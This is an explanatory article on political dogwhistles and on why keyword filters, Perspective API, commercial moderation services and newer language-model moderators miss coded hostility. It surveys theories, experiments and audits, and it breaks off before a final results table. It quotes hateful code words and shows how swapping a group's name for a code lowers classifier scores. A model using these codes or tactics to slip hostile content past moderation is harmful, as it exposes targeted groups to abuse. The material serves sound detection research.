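# Detecting dogwhistles and implicit toxicity in text

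## What dogwhistles are and how they carry two messages

A dogwhistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for most hearers and a second, often hostile, meaning for those who know the code. For example, "cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to most English speakers but "Jewish" to some antisemites. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), the first large computational study of dogwhistles, begins with a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley said it was time to end "the cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners would take this as criticism of well-travelled people, while others would recognise an attack on Jews.

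The hearers who recognise the coded sense ("Jewish") are the in-group. Everyone else is the out-group and gets only the literal sense ("worldly"). This gives the speaker plausible deniability, because if someone objects, he can claim to have meant only the literal sense. Hawley never said "Jewish", and it is impossible to tell from the words of the speech alone what he had in mind.

Paul Ryan, then a Republican congressman, used this kind of defence in 2014 after speaking of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", and of generations of men there not working. His colleague Barbara Lee called the remark a thinly veiled racial attack and said that "inner city" and "culture" were code words for "black". Ryan replied that he had been talking about poverty and the breakdown of families, and said, "This has nothing to do with race" (Khoo, *Code words in political discourse*,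 2017). Such a denial does not always succeed. In *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, Fus-Holmedal (2026) notes that deniability is only one of the things that protect a speaker, and that a dogwhistle's effect also varies with the audience's biases and its social and cultural background.

The term "dogwhistle" comes from opinion polling. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) traces it to Richard Morin of the Washington Post, who wrote in 1988 that small changes in a question's wording sometimes produced very different results, as if respondents heard something the researchers did not. Over the following decades, the word came to mean deliberate manipulation that most of the public does not notice.

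Social media companies and researchers who study political speech or online hate want software that can find dogwhistles in text. Such software has to distinguish a word's ordinary use from its use as a dogwhistle. The information it needs for this depends on how a dogwhistle conveys its second message, and linguists and philosophers disagree about how that happens.

### Neighbouring kinds of language

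Anyone who knows a slur knows that it is derogatory, so a speaker who uses one can hardly deny the insult. A euphemism is milder than the word it replaces, but speaker and hearer normally both know what it means, as with "passed away" for "died".

Algospeak is the respelling or replacement of words to get past automatic filters, such as writing "unalive" for "kill". Its users want to hide the meaning from software but still have every human reader understand it. Algospeak and dogwhistles can overlap. In "Operation Google", white supremacists on the forum 4chan came up with innocuous substitutes for slurs, which they also used to evade moderation. Mendelsohn and colleagues count these substitutes as dogwhistles because an outsider can't guess the target.

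Implicit toxicity is hostility conveyed without slurs, profanity or open attack. Hostile dogwhistles are one form of it, but other forms don't depend on a code. Calling a colleague from a minority "surprisingly articulate", for example, insults the whole group in a way any hearer can see. Jennifer Saul uses the term "figleaf" for a different device, an extra phrase that gives cover to a remark hearers might otherwise easily recognise as racist. *Dogwhistles and Figleaves*, Publishers Weekly's review of Saul's book on the subject, gives the example "I'm not racist but...".

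Some dogwhistles are not hostile. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush said that there was "wonder-working power" in Americans' goodness, idealism and faith. Most of the audience heard ordinary political uplift, but many evangelical Christians heard a line from the hymn "There's Power in the Blood". Saul explains that Bush needed votes both from fundamentalist Christians and from people whom fundamentalism made nervous. Saul finds the same structure in old cartoons, where a joke about *Last Tango in Paris* amuses parents but goes unnoticed by children. A detector therefore has to determine separately whether a use is coded and whether it is hostile.

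### Henderson and McCready: the word signals a kind of speaker

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready start their account of dogwhistles from the fact that people reveal who they are by how they talk. Hearers can tell from an accent or a regional word where a speaker comes from, without being told. Linguists call the kind of person a speaker presents in this way a persona. A word's social meaning is what the choice of that word conveys about the speaker's persona. On this account, a dogwhistle is a word whose social meaning only part of the audience has learned.

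Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, model dogwhistles with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. They argue against treating dogwhistles like slurs or as ordinary implicature, the extra meaning a hearer works out by asking why a cooperative speaker would have chosen those words. Mendelsohn and colleagues explain how "cosmopolitan" works as a dogwhistle. The speaker conveys both a message and a persona. An insider picks up both and concludes from them that the "cosmopolitans" are Jews, while an outsider picks up only the message and takes it literally.

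Henderson and McCready distinguish two types of dogwhistle. Both signal the speaker's persona, but only Type II also changes the message. "Cosmopolitan" used to mean "Jewish" is Type II. Bush's hymn line is harder to classify. Evangelicals might translate it into a statement about the power of Christ, or it might only show them that Bush talks as they do. When Saul presented the example to audiences in the United States, some Christians thought the translation exactly right and others thought it would make the sentence heretical, so even insiders who agree that a phrase is meant for them can disagree about its content.

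Mendelsohn and colleagues divided the types further while they collected their glossary of 340 dogwhistles. Their Type I covers symbols such as emoji and abbreviations, names that members of a group use for themselves, and allusions that depend on the group's own culture. Within Type II they separate terms for concepts from terms for people. The concepts include policies ("law and order"), values that the in-group says it upholds ("sex-based rights"), in-jokes, and conspiracy theories such as the "New World Order", which is antisemitic without naming or describing Jews. The terms for people reach their target by several routes:

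- A stereotype can connect the word to the group. "Cosmopolitan" names the group directly in this way; "inner city" refers to it less directly.
- The connection can be arbitrary or rest on sound, as with the "Operation Google" substitutes.
- The name of one person or institution can represent the whole group. George Soros's name often has this role for Jews.

They also record whether a term began offline, is typical of mainstream politicians' speech, or is used mainly on the internet. Their list of dogwhistles includes both "family values" and "cuckservative", though few speakers would use both.

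If Henderson and McCready are right, a detector mostly needs information about who uses a word. A list of second senses will help with Type II terms. Type I terms keep their usual meaning and convey extra information about the speaker, so they have no second sense to list. A program given one sentence without the author's name lacks much of the evidence that an insider would use.

### Khoo: the word encodes nothing

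The philosopher Justin Khoo thinks the second message of a "code word" comes from the hearer rather than from the word's meaning. In his view, "inner city" means only a poor, densely populated urban area with a lot of crime, and the hearer adds the racial content. He thinks most writers on the subject have misidentified the source of the second message.

Khoo uses a standard linguistic test to argue against a hidden meaning. Some words commit a speaker to claims he does not state outright. "John stopped smoking" commits him to the claim that John used to smoke, so he contradicts himself if he adds that John never smoked. If "inner city" carried a built-in claim that the residents are mostly Black, it should also be contradictory to say that food stamps help many inner city families, most of whom are white. That sentence may be false, but it does not contradict itself, whereas "inner city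 families, most of whom are wealthy suburbanites" does. So the meaning of the phrase includes poverty and location but not race.

The alternative is that the hearer reaches the second message by a short inference. A politician says that a programme will mainly benefit inner city Americans. A hearer who already believes that people in the inner city are mostly poor and Black concludes, perhaps without noticing, that the programme will mainly benefit poor Black people. In general, the speaker says that *x* is C, the hearer believes that whatever is C is also R, and the hearer infers that *x* is R. The politician has said nothing about R and can disown it. The Philosophers' Magazine gives an everyday example, in which a speaker says only that John went outside without an umbrella and leaves the audience to conclude that he got wet. The hearer gains some deniability too, because someone who opposes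 the programme because of R can say, even to himself, that he opposes it because of C.

A speaker can convey the second message without planning to. Khoo imagines a politician who has no beliefs about the racial make-up of cities and is thinking only of poverty, but whose audience still draws the same conclusion.

One objection is that the theory seems to predict the same effect if a speaker replaces "inner city" with "densely populated, high crime, urban areas", because beliefs about inner cities should come into play however the speaker describes the place. Many people would doubt that prediction. Khoo replies that a person's beliefs about a thing can depend on how they are thinking of it. For example, a man might treat Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square and north to south when he takes the train, even though he knows it is one road. Similarly,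 someone might think of inner cities as Black without associating dense urban areas with any race.

The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less simple. If the effect depends on the wording, the theory has to account for what people think when they hear "inner city" as well as what they believe about inner cities. The theory also seems to fit some terms better than others. Neo-Nazis use "88" online for "Heil Hitler", as Saul notes in *Dogwhistles and figleaves*, but hearers have no relevant stereotypes about the number eighty-eight. Khoo does allow for beliefs about an expression itself, and uses them to explain how hearers infer that a person who says "wonder-working power" is probably a Christian. But if an in-group shares the belief that "88" stands for "Heil Hitler", that belief is hard to distinguish from a coded meaning.

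Khoo holds the inference theory provisionally and has not ruled out an alternative, that hearers infer nothing and the phrase merely brings race to mind by association. If the association theory is right, flashing "inner city" on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice should have the same effect, and so should a politician's complaint that opponents talk about the "inner city" to scare voters. Under the inference theory, the complaint should be harmless. This difference matters for detection because the complaint is counter-speech, text that mentions a hostile expression in order to oppose it.

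A detector built on Khoo's theory would need information about what readers believe. The same post by the same author could be coded in one forum and plain in another, and analyzing only the post and its author would not reveal the difference.

### Saul: who knows that the code is at work

Saul, also a philosopher, asks who is aware of what. Dogwhistles can be overt or covert, and each sort can be intentional or unintentional.

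Saul, following the linguist Kimberly Witten, defines an overt intentional dogwhistle as an utterance that the speaker designs to have two plausible interpretations, one of them a private message for part of the audience. The speaker hides this message so that the rest of the audience does not know it exists. For example, George W. Bush often declared his opposition to Dred Scott, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no Black person could be a US citizen. This baffled most viewers, since nobody was proposing to bring back slavery. But opponents of abortion often discuss that decision alongside Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had established a right to abortion, and they understood that Bush wanted Roe overturned.

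Covert dogwhistles influence people who do not notice them. Saul's account draws on the political scientist Tali Mendelberg. After the 1960s, openly racist appeals became increasingly unacceptable in American politics, and most white voters did not want to think of themselves as racist. Many of them still held attitudes that psychologists call racial resentment, including the beliefs that Black people no longer face much discrimination and that their disadvantages come mainly from a poor work ethic. A racist code that these voters understood might well repel them, because they would recognise it as racist, but they would not resist a cue they did not notice.

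The best-known case is an advertisement from the 1988 presidential election. George H. W. Bush's campaign attacked his opponent, Michael Dukakis, over a Massachusetts scheme that gave prisoners temporary leave. The advertisement described William Horton (the campaign called him "Willie"), who raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave. It never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. Data from the campaign show that exposure to the advertisement made resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, but did not make voters more resentful. When Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist, the link between resentment and support for Bush began to weaken. Saul concedes that the movement of the polls proves little by itself, and puts more weight on the change in this link.

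A dogwhistle is unintentional when the people using it do not know what message they are passing on, but it has the same effect as a deliberate one. The Horton advertisement first ran briefly in a small area. Reporters then repeatedly replayed it in stories about crime and negative campaigning, and most of its audience saw it in that coverage. Saul calls such repetitions amplifier dogwhistles and does not hold the reporters responsible for the original message.

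Saul has since renamed the two main types of dogwhistle. In Oxford University Press's *Dogwhistles* (2024), a list of ten examples, a message to those in the know is an "overt code" dogwhistle, and the covert kind is a "covert effect" one. Publishers Weekly gives George Soros's name as an example of overt code and "inner city" as an example of covert effect.

The covert kind fits badly with the definition at the start of this section, because its targets don't "know the code", and it would stop working on them if they did. Mendelsohn and colleagues list "inner city" with an in-group meaning, as though some group uses it knowingly, but for Saul the phrase mainly affects people who would sincerely deny hearing anything racial. The two descriptions can both be true of different hearers. The difference matters in practice because nobody can find a covert dogwhistle by asking the people it affects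 what it means.

Saul's scheme is hard for a detector to apply. The campaign and the reporters used identical words and images, so a detector would need information about the speaker's purpose to separate them. A system that classifies text only by its effects can ignore purpose, but it will treat an unwitting journalist and a propagandist alike. People who label examples for such systems face the same disagreement about intent.

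### One word and two listeners

One hearer can learn a good deal from a word while another learns nothing from it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 10,000 speakers, 500 (5%) are hostile to some group. In a given week, 4% of the hostile speakers and 1% of the others use a certain word, which makes 20 hostile users and 95 others.

An insider knows that hostile speakers use the word four times as often as other speakers do. Of the 115 people who use it, 20 are hostile, so when a stranger uses it, the insider can raise the estimated chance that the stranger is hostile from 5% to about 17%. On a forum where 6,000 of the 10,000 speakers are hostile, 240 hostile speakers and 40 others use the word, so the chance that someone who uses it is hostile is 240 out of 280, or about 86%.

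An outsider thinks that both groups use the word equally often, so the word doesn't change the outsider's estimate, which stays at 5% in the first place and 60% in the second.

The rule behind this is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after hearing the word = odds before × (how often hostile speakers use it ÷ how often others use it)

For the insider, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19 among ordinary speakers, a probability of 4 in 23, and from 3:2 to 6:1 on the forum.

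At 17%, about five out of six people who use the word are not hostile, so a speaker who denies being hostile is probably telling the truth. On the forum, only one in seven is not hostile, so a denial is much less believable. For one word to raise the probability of hostility from 5% to 86%, hostile speakers would have to use it 114 times as often as everyone else, and few ordinary words are used that unevenly. If a speaker uses a second term with the same ratio as the first, the insider's 17% rises to about 46%, and a third term raises it to 77%, provided that each word is independent evidence. In practice, code words tend to appear together, so those figures are too high.

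This is a simpler version of the persona idea, in which the hearer learns something about the speaker. It does not cover Khoo's case, where the hearer draws a conclusion about the topic and need not think about the speaker.

The ratio can also change over time. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle in which speakers must trade off the benefit they expect from a dogwhistle against its deniability. In the example, once outsiders learn that the ratio is four rather than one, they revise their view of the speaker just as insiders do. Something similar happened to the name "Willie Horton". Mendelsohn and colleagues studied a century of the Congressional Record and found that the members of the US Congress who used the name in speeches in 1988 were extremely conservative on average. Soon afterwards, after the advertisement was publicly condemned as racist, the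 average user of the name was much more liberal, and it no longer worked as a dogwhistle.

### Whether hearers really respond differently

All of this assumes that different hearers react differently to the same words. Several experiments have tested that assumption, most of them in the United States and most about race.

The political scientist Bethany Albertson, whose work Khoo cites, tested the two-audience idea with religious language. She showed people a video in which a fictional candidate, Mike Reynolds, gave a short speech about compassion. Only the last sentence varied: it used Bush's phrase "wonder-working power", was openly religious, or had no religious content. Albertson ran the study in 2006 with Pentecostal Christians who knew the phrase and with a religiously diverse national sample. Viewers rated their impression of Reynolds and their likelihood of voting for him from 1 to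 5.

| Last sentence | Pentecostals: impression | Pentecostals: vote | General sample: impression | General sample: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonder-working power" | 3.94 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 3.21 |
| Openly religious | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.03 |
| Not religious | 3.47 | 3.27 | 3.66 | 3.35 |

Among Pentecostals, the coded sentence improved the candidate's image by about half a point over the neutral one and did at least as well as the open appeal. In the general sample, the open appeal lowered Reynolds's score on the voting question by about a third of a point, and the coded sentence lowered it by less than half as much. People who thought that politicians talk too much about religion accounted for much of the loss. These results match most of what the theory predicts, which is a gain among insiders and a smaller loss among everyone else. However, the effect on Pentecostals' votes was weak.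 It fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and further short (p = 0.14) when Albertson included the Pentecostals who did not know the phrase.

The experiments on race test whether a phrase strengthens the link between people's existing racial attitudes and their answers, rather than comparing insiders with outsiders. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley, in a 2005 study that Saul describes, asked a random half of their subjects whether they would rather spend money on prisons "to lock up violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes. The other half got the same question with "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes had no relationship to the answers in the first version. When the question included "inner city", people with negative stereotypes of Black people leaned towards prisons, and people without them leaned towards antipoverty programmes. Saul admits that the people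 without these stereotypes may have noticed the phrase and consciously reacted against it.

A 2007 experiment by Ismail White, which Khoo reports at length, compared coded with explicit racial wording, a comparison that the prison question lacks. White assigned participants to read one version of an invented news story, in which a congressman defended food stamps as a safety net for many "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of white participants' opposition only in the "inner city" version, where the most resentful were less than half as supportive of higher spending as the least resentful. Prejudiced readers were more likely to oppose the programme when they read "inner city" than when they read "African American", so the first phrase was not simply another way to say the second. The deniability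 account predicts this difference, because a reader who would feel racist opposing help for Black families can oppose help for the inner city with a clear conscience.

Some dogwhistles may be ordinary political phrases, which would make a list of code words hard to build. In a 2002 study that Saul also discusses, Nicholas Valentino and colleagues made several versions of an advertisement for George W. Bush that attacked wasteful government spending. Racial resentment had little effect on the choice of candidate among people who saw an unrelated advertisement, but it had more effect among those who saw the political one, even when the pictures showed only medical files and the Statue of Liberty. Saul concludes that "government spending" has itself become a covert dogwhistle. If so, a detector that flagged every such term would flag a large part of ordinary political debate. In the same study,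 however, the link between racial attitudes and the vote disappeared when the advertisement paired its words with positive images of Black families.

According to the University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024), politicians who talk about bias against Christians can signal allegiance to white people in a more palatable way than saying so directly. White Christians in the study thought a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias would also be more willing to fight for white people. They found this politician less offensive than one who complained about anti-white bias.

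Later work has challenged the claim that racial appeals work only while they stay hidden. Mendelberg's experiments found a sizable relationship between resentment and policy views after an implicitly racial advertisement and none after an explicit one. In 2018 Valentino and colleagues reported that explicit racial appeals now worked as well as implicit ones. O'Donnell (2020), in *When Code Words Aren't Coded*, argues that the usual picture, in which politicians must speak in code, cannot account for the openly racist language now common in mainstream politics. After Donald Trump's election, Saul had already begun to doubt that an explicit racist dogwhistle would fail.

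Politicians may therefore need codes less than they did in 1988. People who post on moderated platforms still have a reason to use them, because moderators can remove a post or ban an account for an open slur, whatever voters tolerate. The experiments measured how American adults reacted to campaign language, so they do not bear directly on these platforms. An invented code word on a forum may not affect its readers the way "inner city" in a news story does.

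### Precision, recall and the base rate

Work on detection reports its results in a few standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right. Recall is the share of true items that the detector flags. A detector can buy either one at the expense of the other: if it flags everything, recall is perfect and precision is terrible, and if it flags only the single most blatant post, the reverse is likely. The F-score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1:

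F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little use when coded posts are rare. If one post in a hundred is coded, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

The base rate is the share of all texts that really are coded or hostile. It affects a detector much as the company affected the insider. Suppose a detector reads 10,000 posts on each of two sites, catching 80% of the coded posts and wrongly flagging 5% of the innocent ones.

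| | Ordinary site | Hostile forum |
|---|---|---|
| Coded posts (base rate) | 100 (1%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Coded posts flagged | 80 | 4,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 14% | 94% |
| F-score | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Both columns describe the same program. On the ordinary site, six of every seven posts it flags come from someone who did not intend the coded meaning. Researchers often test on collections in which coded posts are far more common than on a real platform, so the precision or F-score from such a test is a poor guide to performance on the platform unless the base rate is reported too.

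## Why keyword filters and toxicity classifiers miss coded hostility

A keyword filter, the simplest automatic check, flags any post containing a listed word. This works fairly well for slurs, which have few innocent uses. But a dogwhistle has an innocent sense by definition, and that sense may be far more common than the coded one. Mendelsohn and colleagues caution users of their glossary about this. For example, some antisemites use "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as codes, but most people who write about bankers use the word literally.

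### The keyword dilemma

Suppose a word appears in 10,000 posts a day on a platform and has its coded sense in 3% of them. Blocking the word removes 300 coded posts and 9,700 innocent ones, while allowing it leaves all 300 coded posts up. The filter has either perfect recall with 3% precision or zero recall, with no setting in between, because it checks only whether the word is present. Blocking is worthwhile only if one coded post does more harm than the removal of about 32 innocent ones.

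The platform could send every match to human moderators instead. For a single word, they would have to read 10,000 posts a day to find 300 hostile ones, and the glossary has 340 entries.

A filter can also require a second word near the code word, but a reliable one is hard to find. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, measured how strongly each word in tweets containing known code words correlated with hateful use. The hashtag #MAGA had the strongest correlation, at 0.149 out of a maximum of 1. A rule built on that hashtag would miss most of the hateful tweets and flag many tweets from ordinary supporters of Donald Trump.

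### Operation Google

Listing a word also gives people a reason to stop using it. Magu and colleagues studied tweets that used substitutes from Operation Google, a 4chan campaign. It began in September 2016, partly in reaction to Conversation AI, a Google project to detect abuse automatically. "Google" stood for Black people, "Skype" for Jews, "Bing" for Chinese people and "skittle" for Muslims. A platform that blocked "Google" to catch this abuse would also remove a good deal of ordinary conversation about the internet.

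Magu and colleagues collected about a quarter of a million English tweets containing the code words, starting on 23 September 2016, the date of the first reported use. They labelled 1,999 of them by hand and trained a classifier on the other words in each tweet. They counted a tweet as hateful only if it used a code word for a community and targeted that community. A keyword filter would have flagged one user's warning to a racist that everyone now knew what "googles" and "skypes" meant, but under this rule they labelled it harmless.

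The classifier caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets (83%) and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 others (25%). That is much better than a filter, but about half of the labelled tweets were hateful, and coded posts are much rarer in the example of the invented word above. With the same error rates there, the classifier would catch 250 of the 300 coded posts and flag about 2,400 innocent ones, so its precision would be about 9%.

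The campaign is good evidence that people will abandon words they expect software to catch, but weaker evidence about how quickly they replace a code word once it becomes known. Magu and colleagues looked for new terms at the end of their study and found none, though their data covered only about a month and they expected new codes to spread slowly.

### How a toxicity classifier is trained

A toxicity classifier scores the whole text, so in principle it can treat two posts containing the same word differently. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, describe how the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built an early one to find personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages:

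1. They collected comments. Only about 1% of a random sample were attacks, too few to learn from, so they drew two thirds of their 115,737 comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. About 17% of those comments were attacks.
2. They asked at least ten crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment.
3. They turned the answers into a number. If seven of ten workers saw an attack, the comment's label was 0.7.
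4. They broke each comment into short runs of letters and had the program adjust a weight for each run until its predictions came close to the workers' labels.
5. They used the finished model to score comments that nobody had rated.

The simplest version of the model adds up the weights and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

In an example with invented weights, a comment whose word weights add up to −3 scores about 0.05. Adding a swear word with a weight of +4 raises the total to 1 and the score to 0.73. The best version used a small neural network, which combines the pieces in more complicated ways than addition. Given a random attack and a random harmless comment, it scored the attack higher about 97% of the time.

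Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left the commenter's history and the surrounding discussion out of their model. This let anyone test the model by typing in a sentence and made it usable outside Wikipedia. It also removed most of the information about the speaker's persona that, according to Henderson and McCready, insiders rely on.

Jigsaw developed this work into Perspective API, a free service that websites have used since 2017 to score comments. Most of the published evidence on toxicity classifiers and dogwhistles concerns Perspective. Conversation AI, the research group behind it, says the toxicity score is based on how similar a comment is to comments that people have called toxic. The official definition of a toxic comment is one so rude or unreasonable that others will probably leave the conversation. A high score means a reader is likely to see the comment that way, and does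 not measure how much harm the comment does.

Websites choose what to do with a classifier's toxicity score. Rieder and Skop (2021) explain in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that a site can warn people before they post, put the highest-scoring comments at the top of a moderator's queue, or publish anything below a certain score without human review. If a site publishes low-scoring comments automatically, a coded post with a low score appears immediately, without a moderator reading it.

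Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers users no help with moving to another. Past results were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critique based on 241 papers that used or studied the service, cites a team that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer counted as toxic. Each result below therefore describes Perspective at the time of the test, and nobody will be able to repeat it after the service closes.

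### What the ratings teach a classifier

A classifier trained on crowd ratings learns to flag the hostility that raters noticed, and most raters are in the out-group. Suppose one crowd worker in 20 knows a certain code, and a comment's label is the fraction of its ten raters who call it toxic. About 60% of panels will contain nobody who knows the code, and they will give a label of 0 to a comment that is hostile only in its coded sense. If one rater knows the code, the label is 0.1, which is still low enough for the comment to count as harmless for most purposes.

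*How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) describes a comment in Jigsaw's own training data that called its targets "occultist blood suckers" and accused "the zionists" of wanting to start a world war. Fifty-four crowd workers gave it an average toxicity rating of 0.33. The comment is not especially subtle, but a reader has to know the old stories about Jews and blood to see everything that is wrong with it.

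Raters' circumstances also affect what they mark as toxic. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that a participant rated a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high if the participant identified as LGBTQ+, with other factors held constant. Recruiting different raters would therefore produce a different classifier. But members of a targeted group may not know the coded terms used against them. On some French forums, "Suédois" ("Swedes") is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. When labelling a post that used the term, the language model GPT-4o-mini misread it as a price comparison. *ToxiFrench* (2025), which reports the case, adds that a human annotator who did not know the term would probably make the same mistake.

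Perfect raters would not solve the problem, because the words of a dogwhistle occur mostly in harmless text. Suppose a word appears in 1,000 training comments, of which 30 are coded attacks and the rest are harmless. If raters label every comment correctly, 3% of the comments containing the word are marked as attacks. In the Wikipedia data, 11.7% of all comments were attacks, so a model trained on a similar mixture would learn that comments containing the word are less likely than average to be attacks. Other words in the 30 comments might still reveal the hostility, but a careful writer can leave those out.

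Classifiers can also score harmless text as toxic because it names a minority group. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most training comments containing certain terms for race, religion and gender had toxic labels, because people so often used those terms in abuse. The model learned to associate the terms with toxicity. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A writer who replaces a group's name with a code therefore removes one of the features that raise the score, without having to change the rest of the sentence.

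### Swapping the name of the group

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this directly in 2023. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors, and filled each template's gap for a group with an ordinary name such as "Jewish", a slur, or a dogwhistle such as "cosmopolitan". They used racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, the most common kinds in their glossary. They then ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective, which scored each for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity.

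Sentences with dogwhistles had the lowest average scores on all three measures for all three kinds of term. Surprisingly, sentences with slurs had a lower average toxicity score than sentences with the plain names of groups, and the difference was largest for antisemitic slurs. Results varied a good deal between slurs, though, and the N-word almost always scored higher than "Black" or "Black people" in the same sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some of the other slurs as referring to a group. They did not test this explanation, but it fits what Google found about identity terms.

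The experiment probably understates the problem, because its templates were hateful whatever filled the gap, and politicians who use dogwhistles do not usually surround them with open abuse. However, Perspective estimates how a reader will see a comment, so a low score is accurate if nine in ten readers would see nothing wrong with a coded sentence. The mistake is to treat that score as a measure of whether the sentence is hostile.

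Mihaljević and Steffen tested Perspective on 3,642 German posts from the Covid-19 pandemic, about 3,200 of them from the messaging service Telegram and the rest from Twitter. Nine researchers had labelled the posts, and about 19% expressed or discussed antisemitism. A post counted as "encoded" if it used antisemitic codes or stereotypes to attack a supposed elite without mentioning Jews or Israel, for instance by blaming the pandemic on Bill Gates.

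Perspective gave posts concerned with antisemitism a median identity-attack score of 0.70, compared with 0.33 for the others. But across the five attributes tested, median scores ranged from only 0.29 to 0.53 for encoded antisemitism, compared with 0.56 to 0.83 for explicit antisemitism. A moderator using a cut-off of 0.5 would miss more than half of the posts that were encoded or that misused comparisons with the Holocaust, and about a third of the explicit ones.

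Posts that criticised antisemitism scored higher than posts that endorsed it on every attribute except threats. Some of this difference may be due to selection, since most of the critical posts were tweets that the researchers had chosen by keywords related to antisemitism. Comparing individual sentences avoids this problem. The statement that the Holocaust was unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.93 as an attack on identity, while "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.07. A site that relied on these scores would remove counter-speech and publish Holocaust denial.

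Mihaljević and Steffen also replaced the words for Jews in 89 openly antisemitic posts. In one version they instead kept the word and put it inside triple parentheses, which antisemites use to mark someone as Jewish. The table shows how many posts scored above 0.5.

| Version of the 89 posts | Identity attack | Toxicity | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 69 | 60 |
| Triple parentheses | 85 | 66 | 55 |
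| "Zionist" | 84 | 59 | 50 |
| "Globalist" | 73 | 49 | 38 |
| "Satanic Freemason" | 86 | 76 | 67 |

"Globalist" lowered the scores most, but 73 of the 89 posts still passed the cut-off for attacks on identity because the rest of their wording was abusive. "Satanic Freemason" raised the scores, which the researchers attribute to the word "satanic". So the effect of a code depends on how unpleasant it sounds as well as on what it stands for. In a further test, they appended the hashtag "#Juden" ("#Jews") to all 679 posts concerned with antisemitism. The share scoring above 0.5 for attacks on identity rose from 72% to 96%, although the hashtag made no post more hostile.

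### The audit of five commercial services

Other moderation services are similar to Perspective in this respect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective alongside services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Two of its four datasets, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), consist mainly of implicit hate. A language model generated most of the ToxiGen texts, while people wrote those in SBIC. Half of the texts in each set were hateful.

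| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 16.4% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% (probably about 54%) | 5.6% | 53.4% | 9% |
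| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 55% | 21.8% |

One of the audit's ToxiGen figures for OpenAI's service must be wrong. When half the texts are hateful, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The results for the other four services fit this rule, but OpenAI's reported accuracy is 70.3%, while its two reported error rates imply 80.6%. If the accuracy and the 5.6% false-alarm rate are right, OpenAI's service missed about 54% of the hateful texts, much the same as on SBIC.

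With that correction, Google's service missed the fewest hateful texts on both datasets, but only because it flagged so much, including half of the harmless texts on SBIC. Amazon's service had the best balance on SBIC between missing hateful texts and flagging harmless ones. Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts on ToxiGen, compared with 20.9% on Civil Comments, a dataset of mostly explicit hostility published by Perspective's own developer, Jigsaw.

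Perspective missed many hateful texts in ToxiGen partly because of the cut-off score above which a text counts as hate. When given a random hateful text and a random harmless one, Perspective scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time, but many hateful texts that scored higher than harmless ones were still below the cut-off. A site could catch more of them by lowering the cut-off, but it would also get more false alarms. On SBIC, Perspective scored the hateful text higher 74% of the time, so a lower cut-off would help less with text that people wrote.

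The auditors then used a statistical method that hides words in turn to estimate how much each contributes to a score. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed strongly to false alarms. In the hateful texts that the services missed, "lucky", "health" and "brave" were among the words that lowered the scores. The auditors also classified a sample of 1,086 missed texts by hand. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of the reasons they recorded were implicit hate and 8% to 15% were an unfamiliar or indirect name for the targeted group. The second category is the closest to a dogwhistle but accounts for a minority of the reasons, so the audit is better evidence about implicit toxicity in general than about code words.

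### Newer moderation models

Moderation has since moved towards language models, which a site can instruct in ordinary sentences, and smaller "guard" models trained for moderation. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested twelve models, including three older classifiers. They started from 4,745 hateful posts and had a language model rewrite each one as a calm argument with the same hostile conclusion. A second version replaced the group's name with a code. A third also avoided the name, and obscured the hostility with disclaimers and hints. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model recognised as hateful.

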